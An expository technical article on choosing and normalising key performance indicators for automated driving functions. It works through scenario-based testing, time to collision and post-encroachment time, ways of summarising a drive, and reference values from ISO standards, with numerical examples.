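# Rating automated driving functions with key performance indicators: choice, normalisation and acceptability

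## Automated driving functions, test scenarios and KPIs

An automated driving function (ADF) is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle within stated conditions, for example on motorways in dry weather or on the mapped streets of one city. Many engineers who build ADFs use key performance indicators (KPIs) to assess how well the software drives. They take a measurement from a drive, such as the car's sideways acceleration in a bend, and turn it into a score. They can then compare the scores of two versions of the software, or of one version on two roads. A good score does not show that people will want to ride in the car or that an authority should allow it on the road.

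### Who is driving

The industry sorts driving automation into the six levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), according to how much of the driving the system does. At Level 0, a person drives. A Level 1 function handles either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 function handles both while the person watches the road. From Level 3 upward, the system does all of the driving, including watching the road, though at Level 3 a person may still have to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person as long as it stays within its stated conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such restriction on where or when it can drive.

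What separates Level 2 from Level 4 is who notices trouble and who deals with it. Level 2 software recognises only some of the things that can happen on a road, so the person in the driver's seat has to supervise it and step in at once when necessary. That makes this person the driver. A Level 4 system detects hazards itself and, if a part fails or the stated conditions run out, brings the car to a safe state without help. Nobody on board has any share in this, so everybody on board is a passenger, including someone who happens to sit behind the wheel and has fallen asleep. (The levels describe the roles in the design, and people do not always keep to them. A Level 2 driver who reads the newspaper is still the driver, just a negligent one.)

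The roles also affect what a rating is for. A Level 2 driver who dislikes how the car takes a bend can take over immediately. A Level 4 passenger can ask the system to disengage, but SAE International allows the system to delay doing so, so in practice the passenger sits through the bend.

### Why road mileage alone cannot rate a function

Serious crashes are so rare that counting them is a slow way to rate an ADF. Suppose an ADF had the same fatality rate as American human drivers, *p* = 1.09 per 100 million miles. The chance that it would cover *n* miles without a fatality is (1 − *p*)^*n*, with *p* expressed per mile, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* reaches ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 275 million miles. A fleet must therefore drive that far without a fatality before its makers can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.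 *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com, reports this figure from RAND, an American research institute. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence, since the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough.

Measuring the fatality rate takes even longer than bounding it. An estimate within a fifth of the true value requires roughly 96 fatalities, or about 8.8 billion miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover in 400 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, objected to the assumption of only 100 cars and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need 14 years.

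The objection is reasonable, because large fleets now exist. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. So once a function is in service, mileage can be used to rate it on crashes.

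That is too late for an engineer who has to decide whether to release it. Waymo itself describes these data as "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A second difficulty is that the software changes. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of more than six billion test kilometres for a highly automated vehicle and adds that all testing has to start again whenever the system changes. A crash count also doesn't measure how a vehicle drives, and two functions that never crash can differ a great deal in how they take a corner.

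### One curve, described three ways

Scenario-based testing replaces part of the test mileage. Engineers construct interesting situations, mostly in simulation, and vary them deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as widely supported in the car industry. Its vocabulary goes back to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018), which proposes writing the same scenario at three levels of detail to meet incompatible needs within a development project. Experts discussing hazards need a description they can read, while a test bench needs every detail as a number.

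For example, *Simulative Performance Analysis of an AD Function with Road Network Variation* (Becker, Küppers and Eckstein, 2023) used a simple curve to test a prototype ADF at RWTH Aachen University. In the functional scenario, which is the description in words, a car drives along a straight road with two lanes in each direction and then through a curve, with no other traffic.

The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives them ranges or probability distributions. In one of the Aachen versions, the curve has a fixed radius of 50 m, and the lane width follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3.25 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Parameters can also constrain one another. In the motorway example of Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck, so the truck's position along the lane has to be greater than the car's.

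To create a concrete scenario, the engineer, or more often a script, picks one value for each parameter, such as a radius of 50 m, a lane width of 3.31 m, and a specific starting point and destination. The scenario can run only once these values are set. It becomes a test case when the engineer adds criteria for judging the result.

A logical scenario with continuous parameter ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, and dividing the ranges into coarse steps still leaves many. Schütt and colleagues describe a right turn across a pedestrian's path with three variables: the car's maximum speed in 15 steps, the pedestrian's crossing time in five and the starting distance in eight. These give 600 concrete scenarios. Researchers call this problem "parameter space explosion", and it is why scenario-based testing only partly replaces mileage. Someone must choose what to test, and a catalogue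 of scenarios does not cover situations that nobody thought to include.

### What a simulator supplies and what it leaves out

In the Aachen set-up, the commercial simulator CarMaker supplies the road and a model of the car. At each step, it sends the ADF the car's position, orientation, speed, acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning about its vertical axis), along with a list of surrounding objects. The ADF, which also has a detailed map, plans a path and sends back a steering angle and a forward acceleration, and the simulator moves the car accordingly.

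Becker and colleagues deliberately left a good deal out of their simulation. They replaced the cameras and other sensors with an ideal sensor model, so the ADF always receives exact information about its surroundings, even in low sun. Their road has no hills and no banking, although on a real road banking offsets part of the sideways push in a curve. These choices are reasonable for studying how an ADF guides a car, and other simulations include some of the omitted features. But no simulation of this sort includes a person in the seat. It yields accelerations, and any statement about comfort has to be inferred from them.

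Simulation results can also vary between runs of the same scenario. Schütt and colleagues ran one intersection scenario ten times in each of several set-ups and compared the car's path in every run with its path in the first. One driving function in the open-source simulator Carla followed nearly the same path each time. Another varied much more in the same simulator, and in one run the car left its course and drove a circle in the middle of the intersection. The experiment could not show whether the cause was the driving function, its connection to the simulator or the simulator's physics. A score from a single simulated run is therefore one sample, even when the scenario fixes every parameter.

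### Metric, criterion and KPI

Suppose the car takes the concrete curve at a steady 36 km/h (10 m/s). The scenario fixes the road but leaves the speed to the ADF, so the ADF determines the acceleration the occupants feel. A car moving at speed *v* round a circle of radius *r* has a lateral (sideways) acceleration of *v*²/*r*, here 10²/50 = 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity. It would be 1.4 m/s² at 30 km/h and 3 m/s² at 44 km/h. Longitudinal acceleration is acceleration along the direction of travel, when the car speeds up or brakes.

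Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. Lateral acceleration is zero on the straight and must rise to 2 m/s² near the start of the curve. If the rise takes one second, the average jerk is 2 m/s³. If the ADF turns the wheel late and the rise takes a quarter of a second, the average jerk is 8 m/s³ and passengers' heads tip sideways. Peak acceleration is the same in both cases, so engineers usually measure jerk as well.

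Engineers often use evaluation terms loosely, but *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle et al., 2021) distinguishes them carefully. A metric is a formula that turns recorded data into a number with a unit. For example, the metric "peak lateral acceleration" gives 2 m/s² for this drive, but that value alone doesn't determine whether the drive was good or bad.

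A criterion adds a judgement to a metric by combining it with a reference for comparison and an application period, the part of the drive over which the criterion applies (here, from the start of the curve to its end). The reference can be a threshold, which gives only a pass or fail. With a limit of 3 m/s², the drive passes. The reference can also be an evaluation scale, which grades how well the drive meets the criterion, so that 2 m/s² scores better than 2.9 m/s².

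A KPI is a metric that someone has selected to rate the function and has put on a scale from poor to good. It is similar to a criterion with an evaluation scale. The main difference is that someone has chosen the KPI, from everything measurable in the curve, to count towards the rating of the ADF. Becker and colleagues divide a reference value of 3 m/s² by the measured value, so this drive scores 1.5, and they regard any score of 1 or more as good behaviour. They also use criteria to detect failed runs. If the car collides, leaves the drivable area or stands still too long, the test program aborts the run and marks it as failed, whatever the KPIs were up to that point.

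### Two kinds of acceptable driving

"Good" in that last sense is relative to a reference value. Two groups outside the test laboratory have their own ideas of what is good enough.

Passenger acceptability is whether riders find the driving comfortable and safe enough to use, as shown by their ratings or their behaviour. A dissatisfied Level 2 driver switches the function off, while a dissatisfied Level 4 passenger may book a different car next time. Regulatory acceptability is whether an authority finds the evidence sufficient to allow the vehicle on the road. The authority looks at a body of evidence, in which one drive can at most count for or against the vehicle. Even a good set of near-miss measurements is not enough because, as De Gelder and colleagues point out, metrics of how dangerous a single scenario became do not by themselves establish that the whole system is safe.

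A drive can satisfy one group but not the other. If the 50 m curve is in a street with a 30 km/h limit and the car takes it smoothly at 36 km/h, the passenger may notice nothing wrong and happily ride again, but the authority will object that the car broke the speed limit. The conflict can be more serious. Schütt and colleagues warn that tuning the brakes for comfort might lead to more collisions in critical situations, and a passenger who never meets such a situation would only notice the comfort.

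In the opposite case, the curve is on a street with a 50 km/h limit and the ADF constantly corrects its steering, so that the lateral acceleration swings between 1 and 2 m/s² once every second. The car stays in its lane, below the speed limit, and hits nothing, so an authority checking those points would have no complaint. The passenger may still be uncomfortable, since oscillations at around one to two per second can affect comfort, as Konthala, Becker and Eckstein (2024) observe in *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function*. The lateral jerk would not reveal the problem either, because for a smooth swing of this size it peaks at about 3.1 m/s³, well under the reference value of 5 m/s³ that both Aachen studies use.

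The speeding car and the swaying car both have a peak lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², so both score 1.5, the same as a car that takes the curve steadily and legally. These constructed examples show that a car can score well and still drive unacceptably, but not how often this happens in practice. That depends on which metrics engineers pick and where they get their reference values. Finding out requires evidence from real passengers and from the rules that authorities apply.

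## How KPIs are chosen

From the speed, acceleration, yaw rate and steering angle recorded during a single drive through the 50 m curve, engineers can compute far more metrics than are practical to report. They have narrowed the choice by starting from a research question, polling experts, analysing the scenario, or looking for metrics that match what people say about the ride. The approach largely determines which driving faults can affect the score.

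### From a question down to a signal

L3Pilot, a European project with 34 partners, tested Level 3 and some Level 4 functions in ten countries. *Managing Big Data for Addressing Research Questions in a Collaborative Project* (Bellotti, Osman and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project's researchers decided what to measure. They followed the FESTA handbook, a guide to large road trials that recommends working from the top down. The researchers read the literature and the descriptions of the functions, wrote broad questions, divided these into narrower ones and stated a hypothesis for each. They chose indicators only after these steps, then used them to work out which signals the cars had to record.

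Osman (2021), in *Big Data Management Towards Impact Assessment of Level 3 Automated Driving Functions*, gives an example. The broad question is how the ADF affects driving behaviour. This narrows to its effect on speed in different scenarios, and then to its effect on speed in one particular scenario. One hypothesis is that the mean speed is the same as in manual driving, and another is that the standard deviation of the speed is the same. Testing them takes the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the speed, plus a plot of speed over time, and all of these come from one signal on the car's internal data network. (The project's researchers call these numbers performance indicators, but they are still metrics, with no scale from poor to good.)

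The advantage of this method is that every indicator has a stated reason for inclusion. But L3Pilot had more than 100 research questions, and the researchers also reviewed them from the bottom up, checking whether the test sites could generate the data and whether anyone had the time, money and methods to analyse them. They changed some of the questions as a result, so the list depended on feasibility as well as importance.

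Confidentiality also shaped the choice of KPIs. The manufacturers did not want anyone to identify or rank their prototypes, so the shared database contains summaries, such as the mean and maximum over a trip or a single lane change, instead of the full recordings. Researchers can use it to study how automation affects driving in general, but not to rate one company's function. They also can't go back to the recordings to compute different summaries. For example, Zlocki (2020), in slides for the project's summer school, lists "How smooth are lane changes?" among the technical questions. If the stored summaries measure smoothness poorly, only the company that owns the recording can compute a better measure.

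### Asking experts

A quicker way to choose KPIs is to ask experts. *Key performance indicators for assessing the impacts of automation in road transportation* (Innamaa and Kuisma, 2018) reports a survey by VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, for a working group of the European Union, the United States and Japan. Of the 77 respondents, 69 per cent came from Europe, 19 per cent from Japan and 12 per cent from the United States. More than half worked for research organisations, 18 per cent were policymakers or worked for authorities, and 14 per cent worked in the car industry or other industries. They rated indicators in the areas they knew on a scale from 0 ("not at all important") to 6 ("extremely important").

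For vehicle operations, the top indicator was the number of times per 1,000 km that the driver must take manual control, with an average score of 5.69. The duration of handovers requested by the vehicle came second, with 5.63. Emergency decelerations scored 4.97 and the time gap to the vehicle in front 4.75. Maximum jerk came twelfth of 15, with 4.25, and the share of distance driven above the speed limit came last, with 3.79.

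Only about 30 people rated each of these indicators, and Innamaa and Kuisma did not test the differences for statistical significance, so a gap as small as that between 5.69 and 5.63 is not good evidence of a real difference. The 16 respondents who had Level 4 or 5 in mind gave manual takeovers 5.75, which is odd because a Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its stated conditions. They may have been thinking of prototypes, which do carry safety drivers. The rankings at the bottom of the list reflect who answered and what they were asked. Passengers might have ranked jerk higher than twelfth, and traffic police would surely not have ranked speeding last.

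Respondents to the survey could also make suggestions, and some were more interesting than the list. One respondent proposed counting how often the time to collision drops below a threshold such as one second. Another wanted to know whether automated vehicles favour one another at the expense of everyone else.

### Starting from the scenario

Koegeler and Leitner (2019), in *KPI Catalogue Definition*, derive KPIs from a particular traffic situation, whereas a research question or a poll is not tied to one. They wrote their procedure for ENABLE-S3, a European project on testing automated systems, and illustrate it with automatic emergency braking. The function's specified purpose is to avoid hitting the car ahead, or at least to hit it more slowly. That suggests a scenario in which a car catches up with a slower one, and the scenario suggests a KPI, the speed at impact, with a target of zero.

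Koegeler and Leitner then use recordings of real traffic to improve the list. Impact speed is zero in every run without a crash, so a car that stops 3 m short gets the same result as one that stops 10 cm short. To distinguish such runs, they add a KPI for the distance left once the car has come to a standstill, which is negative if there was an impact.

The catalogue also contains "type b" KPIs, such as the initial speeds (30 km/h and 10 km/h in the example) and how far the two cars overlap sideways. These are really scenario parameters, because they describe the situation the function faces rather than how well it performs. Engineers can use them to search recordings for other instances of the same scenario, then work out the impact speed and remaining distance in each one. The results show what happens without the function and so provide a baseline for judging it. Koegeler and Leitner acknowledge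 that this baseline becomes outdated, since traffic changes faster than the database.

### Working back from people's ratings

A specification is less helpful for a lane-keeping system, which steers the car to keep it in its lane. Customers complain that such a system feels nervous or that they don't trust it, and no sensor measures nervousness. In *Attribute-based development of driver assistance systems*, Höfer, Fuhr and colleagues describe how Porsche and the University of Applied Sciences Kempten tried to turn such complaints into numbers.

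The method has three levels. The first is the customer's criteria, such as the sense of safety or the quality of track guidance. Expert test drivers break each of these down into narrower criteria, which form the second level. The third is the measured signals. In workshops, the experts estimate how clearly each of their criteria should be visible in each signal, with 9 for high, 3 for moderate, 1 for low and 0 for none. They may also enter a question mark. The engineers then develop KPIs for the signals that matter. For track precision, they sort the car's distance from the lane centre into a green zone within 20 cm, a yellow zone within 50 cm and a red zone beyond that. A target might be more than 95 per cent of the drive in the green zone and none in the red.

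Höfer and colleagues write that this scheme can make over 80 per cent of the experts' evaluations objective. They give no correlations, so the figure shows only how much of the experts' list has a KPI, not how closely each KPI follows the ratings. Some preferences are also specific to the brand. One KPI measures whether the car drifts outwards in bends or cuts them slightly. Höfer and colleagues consider slight cutting desirable in a sports car, but a maker of family cars could use the same KPI and aim for the opposite.

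*Evaluation and Control Model Design of Human Factors for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a more statistical way to choose KPIs. Drivers filled in a five-item questionnaire about lane changes and turns, with items on smoothness, tension and trust. The researchers then kept the five measurements that correlated best with the answers: forward speed, lateral acceleration, yaw rate, and the rates at which lateral acceleration and yaw rate change.

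Correlation between a metric and drivers' impressions is better evidence than workshop participants' expectations, but it is not yet common. Wei, Pfeffer and Edelmann (2023) warn in *State of the Art*, a review of lane-keeping assessment, that researchers have not always proved these links statistically and that samples are often small. Many publications do not document which manoeuvres the drivers performed, so other teams cannot repeat the tests.

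### What a candidate has to pass

Whatever its source, a metric needs to meet several criteria before it can serve as a KPI. Engineers should be able to measure it, and it should reflect something passengers or authorities care about. It should also respond to changes in the function, add information that the other KPIs lack, and suit the scenario.

A KPI's relevance depends on who will use it. Wei and colleagues describe a study of driving styles whose researchers chose acceleration and jerk over speed because the human sense of balance registers only changes in speed. That is a good reason if the KPI is meant to reflect what passengers feel, but an authority would still want to know the speed.

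The data for a KPI must be accurate as well as available. A green zone of 20 cm either side of the lane centre is of little use if the car's position is uncertain by 15 cm. Höfer and colleagues therefore mapped the test roads in three dimensions and tracked the car with corrected satellite positioning, aiming for an error of less than 5 cm. For everyday test drives they use the car's own camera, which is less precise but quick. A simulator with ideal sensors has no measurement error, which is one reason simulation studies can use KPIs that are hard to measure on the road.

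A KPI must also be sensitive to changes in the function. Impact speed, for example, can no longer distinguish between versions of the software once they all avoid the crash. A metric can also vary when the software has not changed. Schütt and colleagues found that the same software can drive differently in repeated runs of one scenario, so a difference between two versions means little unless it is larger than the spread within each version.

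KPIs can overlap in ways that are easy to miss. In a steady turn, lateral acceleration equals forward speed multiplied by yaw rate, so a car doing 10 m/s with a yaw rate of 0.2 radians per second has a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². Three of the five measurements in the questionnaire study are therefore related, and the other two are rates of change of those three. Each may correlate well with the ratings for much the same reason. An engineer who turned all five into KPIs and averaged them would count one harsh turn several times.

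Criticality metrics measure how dangerous a traffic situation is. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure, called a suitability analysis, for choosing metrics that fit a scenario. The analyst lists the properties a metric must have, ranks these requirements by importance and assesses every available metric against them. The analyst then discards all metrics that fail the most important requirement and repeats this for each requirement down the ranking. If no metrics are left, either the requirements were too strict or the initial list of metrics was too short.

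Their example is a car turning left across oncoming traffic without its own green arrow. To find the most dangerous versions of this turn in simulation, they start with 43 metrics. They first remove three that concern pedestrians. They then remove metrics for following another car and those that produce a useful value only while a collision is predicted. They also remove metrics that only answer yes or no, because the search has to rank scenarios by how dangerous they are. After further cuts for doubtful validity, 14 metrics remain.

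The procedure makes the reasons for each rejection visible, so a colleague can dispute them. But the assessments are expert opinion, and Westhofen and colleagues say that for many metrics they found no evidence in the literature. The procedure also does not compare the remaining metrics with one another. The final 14 include both the braking a car needs to avoid a collision and the "brake threat number", which is that braking divided by the maximum the car can achieve.

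### Time to collision, with numbers

One of the metrics that fell out of the left-turn example is the best known of all. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For a car approaching something straight ahead, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, propose it as a KPI for emergency braking and give the formula

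TTC = *d* / (*v*_ego − *v*_target),

where *d* is the gap and the bracket is the closing speed.

In the ENABLE-S3 example, a car at 30 km/h catches up with one at 10 km/h, so the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s. TTC is 3.6 seconds at a gap of 20 m and 1.8 seconds at 10 m. If the function brakes at that point and the closing speed has fallen to 2 m/s when the gap is 6 m, TTC has risen to 3 seconds, although the cars are closer. The lowest value of the run, 1.8 seconds, is a reasonable measure of how late the function reacted.

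Time to collision (TTC) is a less useful measure of how much danger the car was in, because the same TTC calls for harder braking at higher speeds. If a car is 2 seconds from a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, it is 20 m away, and stopping in time takes a deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), or 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking. At 30 m/s it is 60 m away and needs 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. Westhofen and colleagues therefore advise interpreting TTC in light of what the vehicle can do.

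TTC also fails completely when one car closely follows another at the same speed. If both drive along a motorway at 30 m/s with 5 m between them, the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite, the best possible value, even though the gap would frighten any passenger. Time headway works here because it measures the time the rear car needs to reach the front car's current position, which is 5/30 or about 0.17 seconds.

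### A crossing, where another metric fits better

Infinite values are normal at a junction. Suppose two cars, both driving at 10 m/s, cross at right angles, and their paths overlap in a square patch of road 2 m across. Car A is 4 m long and its front bumper starts 20 m from the patch, so it enters the patch after 2.0 seconds and its rear bumper leaves after 2.6 seconds. Car B starts 34 m from the patch, so it arrives after 3.4 seconds.

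Post-encroachment time (PET) is the gap between one road user leaving a conflict area and the next one entering it. Here it is 3.4 − 2.6 = 0.8 seconds, which is tight. TTC is infinite throughout, because at these speeds the cars never touch. If car B starts 27 m away, PET shrinks to 0.1 seconds and TTC is still infinite. If it starts 25 m away, it hits the back of car A, and TTC at the outset is 2.5 seconds. PET therefore falls gradually as the cars get closer to colliding, while TTC jumps from infinity, its best possible value, to a finite one within the last metre or two. If two versions of an ADF both avoid the crash, an engineer can only use PET to compare them.

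PET also has gaps. It can be calculated only after both cars have passed, so it works for rating a drive afterwards but not for warning the car during it. It also doesn't account for speed, and a PET of 0.8 seconds is much worse at 20 m/s than at 10 m/s. Finally, if car B brakes hard to let car A through and arrives after 5 seconds, PET is a comfortable 2.4 seconds, so an ADF driving car A would score well for a manoeuvre that forced car B into an emergency stop. It therefore makes sense to pair PET with the other car's deceleration.

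### Peak, mean or share of time

Most metrics produce a value at every instant, but a KPI needs one value for the whole drive, and the method used to combine the values can reverse the conclusion about the driving function.

In this example, a car's longitudinal acceleration over ten seconds is 0, 1, 1, 0, −4, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0 m/s², with each value held for one second. (A real trace would be smoother.) The car speeds up a little, brakes sharply once and speeds up again. The table compares this trace with the same trace followed by ten seconds at constant speed, and with that of a car whose acceleration alternates between +2 and −2 m/s² for ten seconds.

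| Summary | One sharp brake | Same, plus 10 s of steady driving | Constant surging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak magnitude (m/s²) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean magnitude (m/s²) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Root mean square (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Share of time above 3 m/s² | 10% | 5% | 0% |

The plain mean is useless because braking cancels out speeding up, but taking the magnitude first solves that. The root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) also removes the signs, and it gives large values more weight than the mean magnitude does. The surging car scores worst of the three on both of these measures, but best on the peak and the share of time above the limit. Neither result is wrong, because a passenger with a cup of hot coffee would mind the single sharp brake, while one trying to read would mind the surging.

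The second column of figures shows that adding ten uneventful seconds halves the share of time above the limit and cuts the root mean square by nearly a third, though the braking was just as sharp. Anyone who averages over a whole trip can therefore improve the score by including more motorway driving. Adding uneventful time doesn't change the peak, but a single faulty sensor reading can determine it, so engineers sometimes use a high percentile instead.

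The share of time above a limit also doesn't depend on how far above the limit the car went. The same issue arises with TTC. Suppose the threshold is 2 seconds, and TTC stays at 1.8 seconds for one second in one drive and at 0.5 seconds for one second in another. "Time exposed TTC", which counts the time below the threshold, is one second for both. "Time integrated TTC" also accounts for how far TTC is below the threshold, so it is 0.2 for the first drive and 1.5 for the second. Westhofen and colleagues think no summary is best in general and call for experiments to compare them.

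### What current schemes cover

A set of individually well-chosen KPIs can still miss something important. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OVPD*, argue that the usual sets concentrate on the automated car's own safety, efficiency, comfort and planning accuracy, and are weaker on traffic rules and the car's effect on surrounding traffic. A function can then score well by pushing into gaps, or by driving so cautiously that the traffic behind it has to wait.

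The dataset covers five dimensions and comes from the 2025 OnSite challenge, a Chinese competition in which 20 teams each drove a real car through 15 scenarios on a closed track with simulated traffic.

| Dimension | How OnSite measures it | Average of the 20 teams (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Full marks unless the car collides, leaves the road or needs a takeover by the safety driver | 89.0 |
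| Efficiency | Marks for completing the scenario, plus more for a short travel time | 66.7 |
| Comfort | Share of time within limits on motion | 85.3 |
| Rule compliance | One point off for each violation | 86.5 |
| Coordination with traffic | Efficiency, safety and comfort of the vehicles within 30 m | 74.5 |

This is broader than the VTT list for vehicle operations, which includes some traffic rules (speeding and the use of indicators) but not delays to other road users. Innamaa and Kuisma put the efficiency of the road network in a separate part of their survey.

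The OnSite results also show how hard it is to find five KPIs that each measure something different. Nine teams have a perfect safety score, so this score does not distinguish them, although their efficiency scores range from 66.8 to 87.4. Every team's safety score equals the percentage of scenarios it passed. The last-placed team passed 40 per cent, and it scored 40 for both safety and rule compliance and 38.7 for comfort. A failed scenario seems to count as zero on every dimension. If so, this team averaged about 97 for comfort in the scenarios it passed, which is better than the winner's 94.2. Its low comfort score would then mostly reflect the failures, which already lower its safety score.

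### What is hard to measure

The OnSite safety score does not count near misses. A car that passes a pedestrian with 10 cm to spare gets full marks, as does one that stops well short. Time to collision or post-encroachment time could be used to measure near misses, but someone would have to choose the right metric for each of the 15 scenarios and set a threshold for what counts as too close.

Wei and colleagues cite a survey of ride comfort in automated cars that names four influences beyond traditional ones such as noise and temperature: the forces on the body, motion sickness, how natural the path seems, and whether the passenger feels safe. According to that survey, most research on planning comfortable paths had only minimised the forces. This is understandable, because forces can be taken from the recorded driving data. The experts in the VTT survey gave the feeling of safety 5.14 out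 of 6 and trust 4.93, but measuring either requires a questionnaire and a passenger to fill it in.

The effect of an automated car on other road users is easiest to measure in simulation, where their reactions are least realistic. In the OnSite challenge, the cars within 30 m exist only in a traffic simulator, so the coordination score depends partly on how the simulator's programmers thought drivers would react. On a public road the reactions are real, but nobody knows how fast the driver behind would have gone without the automated car.

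Most of these metrics also measure only the end of a chain of events. If an ADF detects a cyclist a second too late but still stops in time, the recording shows a hard brake and perhaps a low TTC. An ADF that detects the cyclist promptly but has badly tuned brakes can produce the same recording. These faults need different repairs, and an engineer has to look inside the software to tell them apart.

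## Where reference values come from

Once engineers have chosen a metric, they need a reference value to compare it with. The car in the 50 m curve, with a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², scores 1.5 only because Becker and colleagues use a reference value of 3 m/s². With a reference value of 2 m/s², the same drive would score 1.0, and with 1.5 m/s² it would score 0.75 and fail.

Engineers take reference values from four kinds of source, and a score of 1 means something different for each. If the reference is a design limit from a standard, the car reached the maximum set for a certain type of product. If it is a comfort threshold from an experiment, the drive was about as harsh as motion that some share of the participants disliked. If it comes from human driving, the car drove as harshly as the drivers in a data set typically did, or as harshly as in the harshest one per cent of their manoeuvres.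 If it is the result of another planner (software that works out the car's path and speed) or the speed of the surrounding traffic, the car matched that result or speed.

### The standards behind the Aachen numbers

The longitudinal reference values in both Aachen studies come from ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), which engineers usually call ISO 15622. It covers adaptive cruise control, a function that holds a set speed or, behind a slower car, a set time gap. The 2018 text, the third edition, incorporated ISO 22179, a separate standard for cruise control that can brake to a standstill, and ISO then withdrew the older document. ISO has sent a draft of the fourth edition to its members for comment.

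Konthala and colleagues take their reference values for acceleration (2 m/s²) and deceleration (3.5 m/s²) from ISO 15622. For lateral acceleration, both studies use 3 m/s², which Becker and colleagues credit to ISO 11270, the 2014 standard for lane-keeping assistance. UN Regulation 79, under which authorities in Europe and elsewhere approve steering systems, sets the same limit for lane keeping in passenger cars. It also limits lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, to 5 m/s³, which both Aachen studies use as their reference value. ISO standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer must meet the regulation to sell a car with this kind of steering in those markets.

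### Limits that change with speed

The cruise-control limits are stricter at high speed than at low speed. According to *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), ISO 22179 limits automatic braking to 5 m/s² below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and to 3.5 m/s² above 20 m/s (72 km/h). The limit on negative jerk, the rate at which the braking builds up, falls from 5 to 2.5 m/s³ between the same two speeds. Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre (2019), in *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*, report the same pattern for ISO 15622, whose acceleration limit falls from 4 to 2 m/s².

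Between 5 and 20 m/s, an engineer can draw a straight line. The deceleration limit at speed *v* is then

*a*(*v*) = 5 − (5 − 3.5) × (*v* − 5) / (20 − 5),

which gives 4.5 m/s² at 10 m/s. The other limits work in the same way.

| Speed | Acceleration (m/s²) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Negative jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s and below | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 m/s | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 15 m/s | 2.7 | 4 | 3.3 |
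| 20 m/s and above | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

*Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) finds that the acceleration limits of Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used on the road, are also piecewise linear functions of speed.

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) quotes the same limits from ISO 22179 but assigns the higher values to 20 m/s and the lower ones to 5 m/s. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the two other accounts agree with each other. An engineer who copied it would rate motorway braking too generously. A car that brakes at 4.2 m/s² from 30 m/s scores 3.5/4.2 = 0.83 with the limits the right way round and 5/4.2 = 1.19 with them reversed.

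Becker and colleagues use reference values that vary with speed, whereas Konthala and colleagues use one value for all speeds. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s scores 4.5/4 = 1.13 under the first scheme and 3.5/4 = 0.88 under the second, so the same braking counts as good in only one of the studies. The second scheme, from 2024, is stricter than the standard on gentle braking in town but more lenient on how abruptly a car starts to brake on the motorway. Its constant jerk reference of 5 m/s³ equals the standard's low-speed limit for negative jerk, and the standard permits only half as much at motorway speeds.

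The standard limits average values, not peaks. The stress-testing study gives an averaging time of two seconds for deceleration, while *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) gives one second for acceleration. If a car at motorway speed brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second and then at 2 m/s² for a second and a half, its two-second average is 3 m/s², within the limit of 3.5 m/s². But a KPI that divides 3.5 by the peak gives 0.58. An engineer may have good reasons to rate the peak, since passengers would certainly feel it, but can't use that score to claim that the car broke the standard.

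### "The standard allows it, so it is good driving"

Using a limit from a standard as the mark of good driving relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The standard sets a maximum for some quantity, such as 3.5 m/s² for deceleration.
2. The car stayed below that maximum, measured as the standard prescribes.
3. The standard applies to this type of function on this type of road.
4. The committee put the maximum at the point where driving stops being acceptable.
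5. Everything below the maximum is good, and not merely permitted.

If all five are true, the car drove well. Anyone with a copy of the standard can check the first, and careful measurement can settle the second, but the other three are much harder to defend.

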